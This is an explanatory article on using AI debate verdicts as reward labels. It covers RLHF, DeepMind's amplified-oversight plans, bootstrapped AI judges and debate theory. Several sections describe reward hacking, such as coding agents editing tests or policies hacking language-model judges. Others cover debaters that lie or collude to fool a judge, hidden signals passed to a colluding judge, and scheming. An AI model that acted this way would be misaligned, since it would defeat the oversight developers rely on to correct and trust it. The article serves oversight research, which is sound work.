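# Using debate verdicts as reward labels for training an answer-generating model

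## How a debate verdict becomes a training label

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, either a human or a weaker language model, reads the argument and gives a verdict on who is right. A user can take the verdict as advice on that question. Developers can also use it in training as a label that marks an answer as good or bad. A language model, called the policy, learns from many such labels to give good answers, and it then answers users without holding a debate.

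### Learning from feedback

Language models first learn by predicting text. Developers then commonly refine them by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples an answer, receives a number for it (the reward), and shifts its probabilities towards answers with higher rewards. For most questions, no program can compute that number. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), got around this by having a human overseer compare two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. The two answers and the pick form a preference pair.

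People cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. It gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and in the standard version, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

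$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being picked, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 88%. Once the scores fit the recorded picks, they serve as the reward for training the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rewrites the same learning problem so that the policy can train directly on the preference pairs, without an explicit reward model. DPO is simpler, but carefully tuned reinforcement learning on newly generated answers can outperform it on harder preference data.

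Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces the human labeller with a language model. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an AI's preference probability replaces the human one, and the results then depend on how closely the two agree. Lee and colleagues, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), found that AI labels performed about as well as human ones for summarisation and dialogue. Taking the reward straight from a language model's score during training, with no reward model, did better still.

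When a question has an answer key, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the correct one and assign a reward of 1 or 0. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Debate researchers use RLVR as an upper reference point because it shows roughly how well the same policy could perform if the judge made no mistakes. There is little reason to run a debate on questions with an answer key, except to test whether debate works.

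Without an answer key, the procedure depends on the labeller's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of coding systems that edit the test cases so that they always pass. A labeller who misses the edit rewards the cheating, and the policy learns to repeat it. Researchers call this reward hacking: the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which uses AI to help judge outputs that people cannot judge unaided. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

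### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from the observation that some answers have flaws too subtle for a human to find. An AI could point the flaws out. But a claimed flaw may itself be mistaken, in ways just as hard to see, so another AI should be free to attack the claim, and so on. They turned this regress into a game:

1. Two agents see a question.
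2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning.

The running example is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only the opening answers would have chosen Bali without considering the passport, and one who also heard Alice's objection but not Bob's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debate continues until one side no longer believes it can change the judge's mind.

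The full case for Bali is a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each has picked the best move it could find at every step, so the judge can infer something about the unexplored branches from that path. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end of the game. They also give an idealised result in which a judge with modest computing power can settle a far larger class of problems by judging perfectly played debates than by checking answers directly. This result assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

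The method then depends on the central claim of the 2018 paper, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Their only experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The players were not trained but chose their pixels by searching through possible games, so the experiment tested the debate game and not a trained answerer. The following year, Kovařík showed how to train an image classifier by debate, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

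Researchers usually test whether debate helps a judge by comparing it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no critic replies. In the older form, described in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), the experimenter assigns the answer at random, so the consultant often has to defend a false one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer. This is the fairer comparison for training, because ordinary RLHF and RLAIF also score answers the model produced itself.

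The most recent test with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), gives debate some support. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total and covered ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know. About half of the judges started with the wrong general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy barely changed with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and a policy trained on its final verdicts would still get the wrong label more than 40% of the time. Results for language-model judges were less consistent. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of the usual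 threshold for significance. These results matter here because most training experiments use a language model as the judge.

### Who debates, and which model learns to answer

OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the paper *AI safety via debate* describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". It does not specify which model should receive the signal. Developers can choose from three basic arrangements.

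(a) In the separate-policy setup, the policy writes answers and never debates. Other models with their own weights debate those answers, and the verdicts serve as the reward labels. Developers can freeze the debaters or train them too, and make them larger or smaller than the policy.

(b) With shared weights, one model is both the policy and the debaters, and the prompt sets its role. Irving and colleagues liked sharing weights between the debaters because it keeps them equally strong; a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. If the policy shares the weights too, the critic improves along with the answers it has to criticise. The drawback is that what the model learns in one role carries over to the others, so what it learns about swaying a judge can affect how it later answers users.

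(c) The policy's answer is the opening move of the debate. A critic attacks it, the proposer may reply, and the judge decides. At deployment, the model produces only the opening move. Irving and colleagues already noted in their 2018 proposal that the debate can end at test time once the agents have stated their answers.

In most published training runs, the same weights produce both the answer and the debate, and the answer serves as the debate's opening move. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them. If solutions improve in such a run, the verdicts may have been good labels, practice at criticism may have improved the shared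 weights, or both. Distinguishing these effects requires a separate policy for generating answers.

Some methods have a model argue with itself without using the verdict as a reward. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one policy answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges the dispute, and answers again. The reward comes from an answer key, so the method is RLVR with a debate step.

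### From the verdict to the policy

The simplest method uses the verdict directly as a reward. The critic examines a single answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Kenton and colleagues collected eight independent votes from their judge per debate. The proposer's reward was the fraction $r$ of votes in its favor, and the critic's was $1-r$, so six votes out of eight for the proposer gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. The reward always applies to an answer that the current policy has just written, but every answer sampled in training needs its own debate.

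A verdict can also label a preference pair. Debaters argue over two answers to the same question, the judge picks the better one, and developers train the policy on the pair with DPO or a similar method. Developers can collect the pairs in advance, but the pairs become outdated as the policy changes, because they contain answers it would no longer give.

In the third route, developers run debates over a stock of answers and train a reward model on the verdicts. The reward model then scores millions of new answers, given only the question and the answer. This takes little compute, but it loses part of the benefit of debate, because the reward model must detect from the answer alone a flaw that the judge could recognise only with the debaters' help. It might be able to, since it can be as large as the policy and can learn from thousands of cases.

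Irving and colleagues also proposed training a reward predictor to stand in for the human judge. Unlike a reward model that scores answers without a debate, this predictor reads debates, so it saves human time but still requires a debate for every answer. They reasoned that it could be weaker than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. That reasoning does not apply to a model that has no debate to read.

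### One label from start to finish

Suppose developers want a policy to answer questions about long contracts, and they have chosen to train a separate policy with preference pairs. One training question is whether a tenant with a ninety-page commercial lease may leave after three years without penalty.

The policy samples two answers. Answer $y_1$ is "Yes, clause 14 allows it with six months' notice," and answer $y_2$ is "No, leaving in the third year costs three months' rent." The judge doesn't have time to read all ninety pages and, without a debate, might well pick $y_1$ because it cites a clause.

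Two debaters who have read the lease now each defend one answer. The defender of $y_1$ quotes clause 14. The defender of $y_2$ quotes Schedule C, which charges three months' rent to anyone who leaves before the fifth year. The first debater replies that Schedule C applies only to subtenants. The second quotes the schedule's opening line, which names the tenant and any subtenant. The judge, who can look up that line, decides for $y_2$.

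The training record holds the question, the two answers and a mark saying that $y_2$ beat $y_1$. The arguments drop out. Whatever the judge learned about Schedule C reaches the policy as a single bit. With DPO, the policy then takes a small step to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

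where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift from that copy. At the start $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The step makes $y_2$ more probable relative to $y_1$. As the gap between them widens, this pair pulls less and others take over. One pair teaches the policy next to nothing about leases in general. Over thousands of them, the hope is that it picks up the habit of checking whether a later schedule overrides a clause.

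The debaters may also be trained, for example with a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Because each debater has to defend an assigned answer, this rewards winning with either answer, not saying which is better. The hope is only that two opponents who are motivated to win will point out the relevant lines of the lease. A different protocol lets the first debater choose its answer, which gives it an incentive to pick the one that is easier to defend.

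Developers could also stop after training better debaters and leave the policy unchanged, as Arnesen and colleagues did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued over two given answers to reading-comprehension questions, with an even chance of having to defend the wrong one, and success was measured by how often the judge chose the right one. Higher judge accuracy means better labels, but it does not yet mean a better answerer, because no model in that set-up learned to answer. Julian Michael, who worked on these experiments, said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the studies had shown that a supervisor can reach higher accuracy, while the goal is to train models that do. Debate theory has a similar gap. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier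 work mostly analysed the game between debaters who already know the judge, and largely ignored debate's role as a training protocol.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A judge who rules on a single answer can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Elasky and colleagues consider false positives worse for training, because they teach the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false negatives only withhold a reward the policy had earned. Either error can come from an honest mistake or from judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. If the first debater in the lease example had invented a convincing exemption and its opponent had not caught it, the label would have favoured $y_1$ and training would have moved the policy in the opposite direction.

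With preference pairs, an error puts the two answers in the wrong order. When both sampled answers are wrong, the verdict still has to rank one above the other, a problem that doesn't arise when accepting or rejecting single answers. Michael calls the problem of making that choice push the model in the right direction "a little bit underexplored".

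## What Google DeepMind proposes

The lease example follows a recipe from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who gave it off the cuff when someone asked him what the debate agenda was about. It applies to any task in which an AI turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, such as answering a question, chatting or acting as an agent:

1. Sample two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$.
2. Assign one AI to argue for each output. The two debaters are typically copies of the same model.
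3. Have a judge pick the winner.
4. Train the debaters by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Treat the winning and losing outputs as a preference pair for the original task, and train on the pair with DPO or a similar method.

Step 4 improves the debating, and step 5 improves the answers. Ideally, Shah would have debaters that are about as capable as the AI that does the task, and often the same system, sharing weights. The pairs from step 5 could equally be used to train a separate policy.

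Shah at first hoped that the debaters would have an incentive to say which output is better, but gave up that hope when someone pointed out that they don't choose their sides. More therefore depends on the judge, who has to choose well based on whatever the debaters say. In the protocol where the first debater picks its own side, developers could also train the policy on the probability that this debater would have picked the policy's output. The judge's verdict would then affect the policy only indirectly, through the debater's learned choices.

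He wants "a reward signal that the AI cannot hack". He accepts that a policy trained on such a signal could still behave badly in situations that training didn't cover.

### The 2025 plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with Shah as first author, includes the formal version of the proposal. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper on 2 April as a starting point for conversations with the wider industry. The paper traces misalignment to specification gaming, in which the AI exploits a flaw in the reward, and goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is fine on the training examples but the AI pursues some other goal in new situations. Amplified oversight addresses only specification gaming, so the plan combines it with training on a wider range of inputs and with monitoring after deployment.

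The goal of amplified oversight is to produce feedback on a single input and output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for that output and had unlimited time to reflect. The paper gives the example of a person rating a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, when the move may be excellent for reasons the rater can't see. If people can't answer a question, no one can directly measure how close a method's feedback on it comes to this standard.

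Debate is meant for tasks where simpler methods fail, including automatic checks, RLHF and a lone AI critic. This makes it hard to test, because debate adds little to RLHF on easy tasks, and the models can't start learning if a task is too hard for them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives two reasons for concentrating on debate. Debate's theoretical properties let researchers study parts of the problem before superhuman AI exists, and language models are now good enough to try it out. The main alternative the paper considers is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers accept flawed human labels and try to train the model to generalise well from them. The team is more hopeful about improving the labels than about controlling how a model generalises from bad ones.

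Because resources for oversight are limited, the plan proposes approximating the resource-intensive signal with a reward model or a prompted language model, then applying that approximation widely. To address the bottleneck in the lease example, where a whole argument about Schedule C was reduced to one bit, it also suggests getting more information from each comparison, for example by asking for corrections or written feedback. Shah's recipe does neither, and neither does the method the team tested in 2026.

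### When people are wrong about the easy questions too

Debate replaces a hard question with easier ones that people can supposedly answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that people may be systematically wrong even about fairly simple questions. Raters may favour longer answers, answers that match their own views, or whichever answer they read first or last. They are more likely to use such shortcuts when tired.

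Random errors in the labels tend to cancel out, but if the judge consistently prefers long answers, the model trained on its verdicts learns to write long answers. Debate doesn't automatically prevent this. An opponent can tell the judge that an answer is padded, but if the judge favors padding, both debaters have a reason to pad.

The paper suggests that developers either avoid situations in which the bias is extreme or model how people deviate from their considered judgement and correct the labels accordingly. It calls the second approach ambitious. The correction would need separate evidence about what people would conclude on reflection, which is hard to get for the questions that made debate necessary.

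### Using the last model to judge the next

Human oversight of every action in a training run is too expensive, so the 2025 plan uses AI judges for much of the oversight. A judge can also be misaligned, and although it has few ways to do damage directly because it only evaluates outputs, it could collude with the policy by letting bad behaviour pass.

The plan's solution is bootstrapping, in which developers use the previous, already aligned generation as the judge when they align a new model. Such a judge should try its best. Shah has also said he wants to bootstrap to keep the gap between the debaters and the judge fairly small. This fits the plan's assumption that AI capabilities won't make large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort.

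*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is clear that bootstrapping supports only its first line of defence, which is to prevent misalignment. The second line assumes that prevention has failed and tries to limit the harm. There, developers can't assume that the old model is trustworthy, and precautions designed for a misaligned coding agent won't necessarily contain a misaligned judge. The paper suggests several measures for this case:

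- Use judges that capability tests show to be unable to collude.
- Plant failures among the outputs, made by slightly altering real ones, and check that the judge flags them.
- Paraphrase the policy's outputs and remove irrelevant details, so that the policy has fewer ways to send the judge a hidden signal.

Planted failures are a useful test for collusion because a colluding judge has to be consistent. If it lets a kind of bad behaviour pass only half the time, the penalties from the other half are probably enough to train the behaviour out. The test can still miss collusion that depends on a particular feature of the input if none of the planted failures has that feature. Google DeepMind thinks it would be quite hard for the policy and the judge to coordinate on such a feature.

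### The 2026 version

The 2025 plan kept people involved but did not specify how. Kenton and colleagues gave a more definite answer in an August 2026 blog post about their training experiment. Their best guess is that current AI systems will provide the reward for training the next generation. Debate would then be used to make those AI judgements as accurate as possible.

Google DeepMind has practical reasons for using a language model as the judge. Many tasks are what it calls fuzzy, meaning that no program can check whether the output is good. Examples include writing and open-ended research, but also parts of coding, because code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. People could judge some of this work, but a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, and training needs verdicts quickly. In a discussion of an earlier debate paper, a member of the team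 had said that language-model judges would need significantly more validation before anyone used them to align a model in practice.

In this version, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol instead of labelling outputs. If the policy is a coding agent, for example, a developer might write a rule that the judge should reject any solution that changes the tests, read a sample of debates, and tighten the rule after finding one in which the agent changed the test settings instead. Human judgement still enters the training, but through a few decisions that affect every label, so a bad rule does more damage than a bad label. Kenton and colleagues don't specify how often people would audit, or how an auditor would recognise a wrong verdict on a task that people can't judge unaided.

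The debate also differs from Shah's recipe in that the judge rules on a single answer, the proposer's opening move, rather than a preference pair. The paper by Kenton and colleagues reports a test of pairwise preferences without a critic, in which the judge saw two solutions side by side. The policy hacked that judge faster than one that saw a single solution at a time. This doesn't test Shah's recipe, in which debaters would argue over the pair, but it is a reason not to expect much from the pairing alone.

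### What better labels are supposed to prevent

Kenton and colleagues say the primary aim of training with debate is to stop mistakes in ordinary supervision from teaching the model bad habits. The fuzzy tasks could include questions designed to teach honesty or discourage deception, but they don't expect the main benefit to come from these.

Their example is again a coding agent that earns a high reward by editing its own tests. One such reward may do little harm, but if it happens often enough, the agent could learn more generally that it may ignore what the user wanted as long as the result looks good. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow fault in training leads to general bad behaviour. If a critic pointed out the edited tests, the agent would lose the reward before the habit formed.

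The argument is that debate leads to fewer rewarded mistakes, and that fewer rewarded mistakes lead to a better-behaved model in general. In the team's experiment on mathematics problems, the judge kept telling correct solutions from wrong ones for longer when training used debate, which supports the first claim. The experiment didn't measure the second. Kenton and colleagues leave the connection to scheming and deception for future work.

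Safety researchers disagree about the second link. In an exchange with Shah, one argued that exploitation of a flawed reward is unlikely to cause a catastrophe without warning, because earlier models would have shown milder versions of the same failure. On this view, the best reason to work on scalable oversight is that bad rewards make AI less useful. Shah was also less worried about direct exploitation of the reward, but still had some concern. He was much less sure about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later, and he thought bad rewards might have a large effect on it. He also liked the idea of getting more useful work out of smaller models, since he thinks a smaller base model with the same competence is less likely to scheme.

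### Why the critic may lie

Only the opening answer reaches users, so the team mostly doesn't care what the critic does as long as the answer improves. The critic should attack every solution as hard as it can, including correct ones, and it may lie. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt, though a prosecutor might be a closer comparison. The critic's attack should usually work better when the solution has a real flaw.

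Google DeepMind accepts some false negatives. The team regards the protocol as conservative because the proposer has to write a solution that survives any objection the critic raises after reading it. Rejecting some correct answers is reasonable if the alternative is to let wrong ones through. It becomes a problem when false objections work about as well as true ones, because the reward is then a poor measure of correctness. The team ran into this problem when it didn't limit the length of critiques. The critic hacked the judge, and accuracy collapsed. However, the limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw properly.

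The indifference to the critic's honesty would be easier to accept if the critic and the answering model had separate weights. In the 2026 experiment they shared weights, so roughly half of each training batch taught the answering model to attack answers by any means that work. The model may keep the two roles apart, and its opening answers did improve, but the experiment didn't test whether the deployed model had become more willing to mislead people in other settings. Kenton and colleagues mention separate weights as an option that would double the memory needed.

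Kenton and colleagues write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. A critic can lie and still do its job, as long as it is trying to win. But two misaligned debaters could agree to fool the judge, with the critic ignoring the proposer's real flaws and raising only objections that are easy to answer.

The team therefore separates training from AI control, which tries to get safe work from models that may already be misaligned. For training, it proposes starting with models "not so misaligned that they collude". The rewards then discourage collusion from the start, because the proposer's gain is the critic's loss. A critic that keeps quiet about a flaw misses out on reward whenever pointing it out would have swayed the judge, so training pushes it to speak up. This corrects small departures from competitive play, but there is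 no assurance that it would work on two models that already collude reliably and never try anything else. For developers who want to use debate for control, the team recommends first training the models to debate, then occasionally running a full debate after deployment.

### Combining human and AI raters

In related work, Google DeepMind keeps people as raters and studies where they still improve the ratings. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two methods in a post about this work. Rater assistance gives a person an AI helper. Hybridization has people and AI rate separately, then uses whichever rating is likely to be more reliable for each item.

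*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. The AI rater ran 50 times per sentence, each time searching the web for evidence and giving a rating. The majority rating counted as its answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with it served as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, the sentence went to people instead.

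| Source of the labels | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with low-confidence sentences sent to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences fell below the threshold. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human ratings there therefore adds about 30 correct labels, or 1.6% of the whole set, which accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the labels because they rated only the sentences where the AI's confidence was low and its ratings were weak. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it.

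The kind of help mattered more than the amount. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help on the low-confidence sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and judgement, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. The only form that helped significantly was search results with selected quotations and no conclusion from the AI, which raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

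One of the nine conditions was a simple debate. Raters saw two complete AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people without help and significantly less accurate than people who saw only the evidence. They may have ignored the arguments. This is weak evidence against debate, because no one had trained the model to argue both sides, neither side could reply to the other, and raters were given twice as much text as in the next longest condition. The result still suggests that a human judge might learn more from a debater's quotations than from its rhetoric.

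In a later round, the same pool of raters had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them significantly. Seeing the AI's reasoning, judgement and confidence now made them worse. Practice may also explain part of the rise to 91.3% in the table, because people who had taken part before could join that round. Sending the low-confidence sentences to practised raters without any assistance gave 90.3%.

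No one trained a policy on these labels. Debate could use the same routing, with a person reading the debates in which the AI judge is unsure. This works only if the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy. A policy or critic that has learned to hack the judge may well lead it to give wrong verdicts with high confidence, and a person would never see those debates.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better overall. People may have different weaknesses from AI, which would make the combination harder to hack, and they can watch for AI raters that sabotage the process. The researchers also say that people are more accurate than AI by definition on questions about human preferences. A reader of the post by Bridgers and colleagues, which made the same claim about human values, objected that this holds only for easy cases. People answer the same question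 differently in different contexts, and they sometimes reject their own answer when asked to reflect on it. The 2025 plan's concern about systematic human error is consistent with this objection. If people can be wrong by their own later standards, a human label is evidence about human values but does not define them.

### Does the scheme assume alignment at the start?

Bootstrapping must start with an aligned model. One critic of the 2025 plan objected that no fully aligned model exists or will exist soon. He argued that a judge can at most make its successor as well aligned as itself, and will probably make it somewhat worse. He also cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. He was willing to assume that a human judge wants to find the truth, but thought this was a wild assumption to make about an AI judge.

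One of the plan's authors replied that alignment could improve from one generation to the next as well as decline. A more capable model is better at finding inputs that would make a model misbehave, so developers can train its successor on a wider range of situations. He also denied that developers must give debaters the goal of finding the truth. The protocol is supposed to make honesty a winning strategy even for debaters whose only goal is to win, though he granted that reinforcement learning may not find that strategy. On Goodhart's law, he asked what was being optimised across generations that would drift away from what people want.

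In later work, every policy that Kenton and colleagues trained directly against a language-model judge learned, within a single generation, to hack the judge for a higher score. They now suspect that models would learn to hack any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. So the critic was right about the danger, at least when training doesn't use debate. Whether the errors build up over several generations is a separate question.

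The critic and the author also disagreed about whether RLHF provides a good enough starting point. The critic thought that it only hides problems and already doesn't work, while the author thought that it does work for current models. If RLHF produces models that are honest enough to judge in good faith and competitive enough not to collude, bootstrapping can start with them. Being aligned enough not to collude is a much weaker requirement than being fully aligned, and developers can partly test for it with planted failures. But the 2026 experiment covers only one step of bootstrapping, since no one then used the resulting model to judge a successor.

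## What debate theory guarantees and what a safety case requires

Whether honesty is a winning strategy in debate, as Google DeepMind hopes, is partly a mathematical question. Theorists describe a debate as a game with exact rules and work out how the best possible players would behave. Results since 2018 replace the assumption of unlimited computing power with other assumptions.

### Checking one step of a long record

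*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks that a person with enough time could check by reading a complete record of the work. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. An AI follows a written plan to search for studies, leave out those with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgement, and a large review could involve thousands of such decisions.

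In the simplest version of the protocol, the proposer writes down every step. The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs about $T \log T$ computing time, not much more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the record is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

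People don't always agree, so a second version works with probabilities. Suppose the proposer leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of raters would call it clearly flawed. If the critic disputes this, raters vote on the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters. Small errors could add up over thousands of steps, so the theorem requires the plan to be robust, meaning that if every probability of a "yes" shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most $K\delta$. The number of judgements then grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the record, though it can still be large. For $K=1$, the sample size in the published protocol works out at about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step. This is a worst-case figure from a proof, and the computer-checked version of the theorem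 uses different constants.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The proposer must be able to write a complete record that people could check. If the task is to find a solution, the honest debater must already have one. Both debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and the human answer about a single step counts as correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions, which is the concern for anyone who wants to train on the verdicts.

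They also keep running the debate after deployment, without human involvement. Users can trust the proposer's output as long as the critic raises no objection. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a policy that answers without a debate.

Results of this type may not require two debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents single-prover protocols for the same kind of problem, in which the computation depends on human judgement.

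### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step of an argument defeats much of the purpose of debate, which is to settle a question by following one path through the argument. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested this kind of debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

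Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. Take a number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A standard test quickly shows that $N$ is not prime, so both debaters know it. A dishonest proposer nevertheless claims that $N$ is prime, and argues as follows:

1. If $N$ were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than $\sqrt N$.
2. There is no such factor in the lower half of the range up to $\sqrt N$.
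3. There is no such factor in the upper half.

Exactly one of the last two claims is false, and the critic has to say which. If it attacks the true one, it loses. Otherwise, the proposer splits the half that the false claim covers into two quarters and makes the same pair of claims about them. The critic has to choose correctly about a thousand times in a row before the debate reaches a single number that the judge can check by division. A critic that could do this reliably could factor $N$, for which there is no known efficient method. If the critic guesses, the judge will almost certainly end up looking at a true claim.

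Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because the critic could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that its failure to find the factor means little. The physics arguments worried them more. For every physics question they had been studying, they could construct an obfuscated argument that looked much like an honest one. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong, assumes it, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater has either a true claim to defend or a stock of plausible false ones to build on.

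If the critic must locate a flaw to win, obfuscated arguments win and the training labels contain false positives, but if general doubt is enough, long and correct arguments lose too, and the labels contain false negatives. The judge can't tell an obfuscated argument from a correct one by checking a few steps, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is also correct.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert can't write down steps that a layperson could verify.

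### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. The critic, called the estimator in this protocol, only has to state sensible probabilities instead of finding the flaw, and the proposer has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
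2. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The proposer picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim.

In each round, the proposer earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities disagree with its previous probability in the direction the proposer predicted. The reward grows with the size of the disagreement, and the estimator loses the same amount.

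In the earlier example, suppose the proposer defends the false claim that $N$ is prime by splitting the range into ten parts and claiming that each contains no factor. If the estimator believes that exactly one of these claims is false but has no idea which, it can assign each a 90% probability of being true and assign zero probability to all ten being true. This is consistent with its initial view that $N$ is not prime, so the proposer gains nothing from the comparison. Whichever part the proposer picks probably contains no factor, in which case the estimator's 90% was off by only ten percentage points. After another split into ten, the error falls to one point. The proposer would have to know where the factor is to earn more.

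Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest proposer, there is an estimator that uses not much more computation than the proposer and whose probabilities the proposer cannot distinguish from the truth on average. An honest proposer can still earn a positive payoff against any estimator, provided it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable.

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. One example in the paper is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to turn out worthless before the majority disappeared, so $\rho = 4$. An argument with ten steps that must all be correct has $\rho = 10$, because a 10% doubt about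 each step can be enough to remove all confidence in the conclusion. Many mathematical proofs have this form. A proposer that has only unstable arguments for a true answer loses.

The protocol therefore avoids false positives by accepting more false negatives, which matches Google DeepMind's preference for a conservative judge. But a policy trained this way may learn to avoid true answers that depend on a long chain of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims by computer and using debate for the rest.

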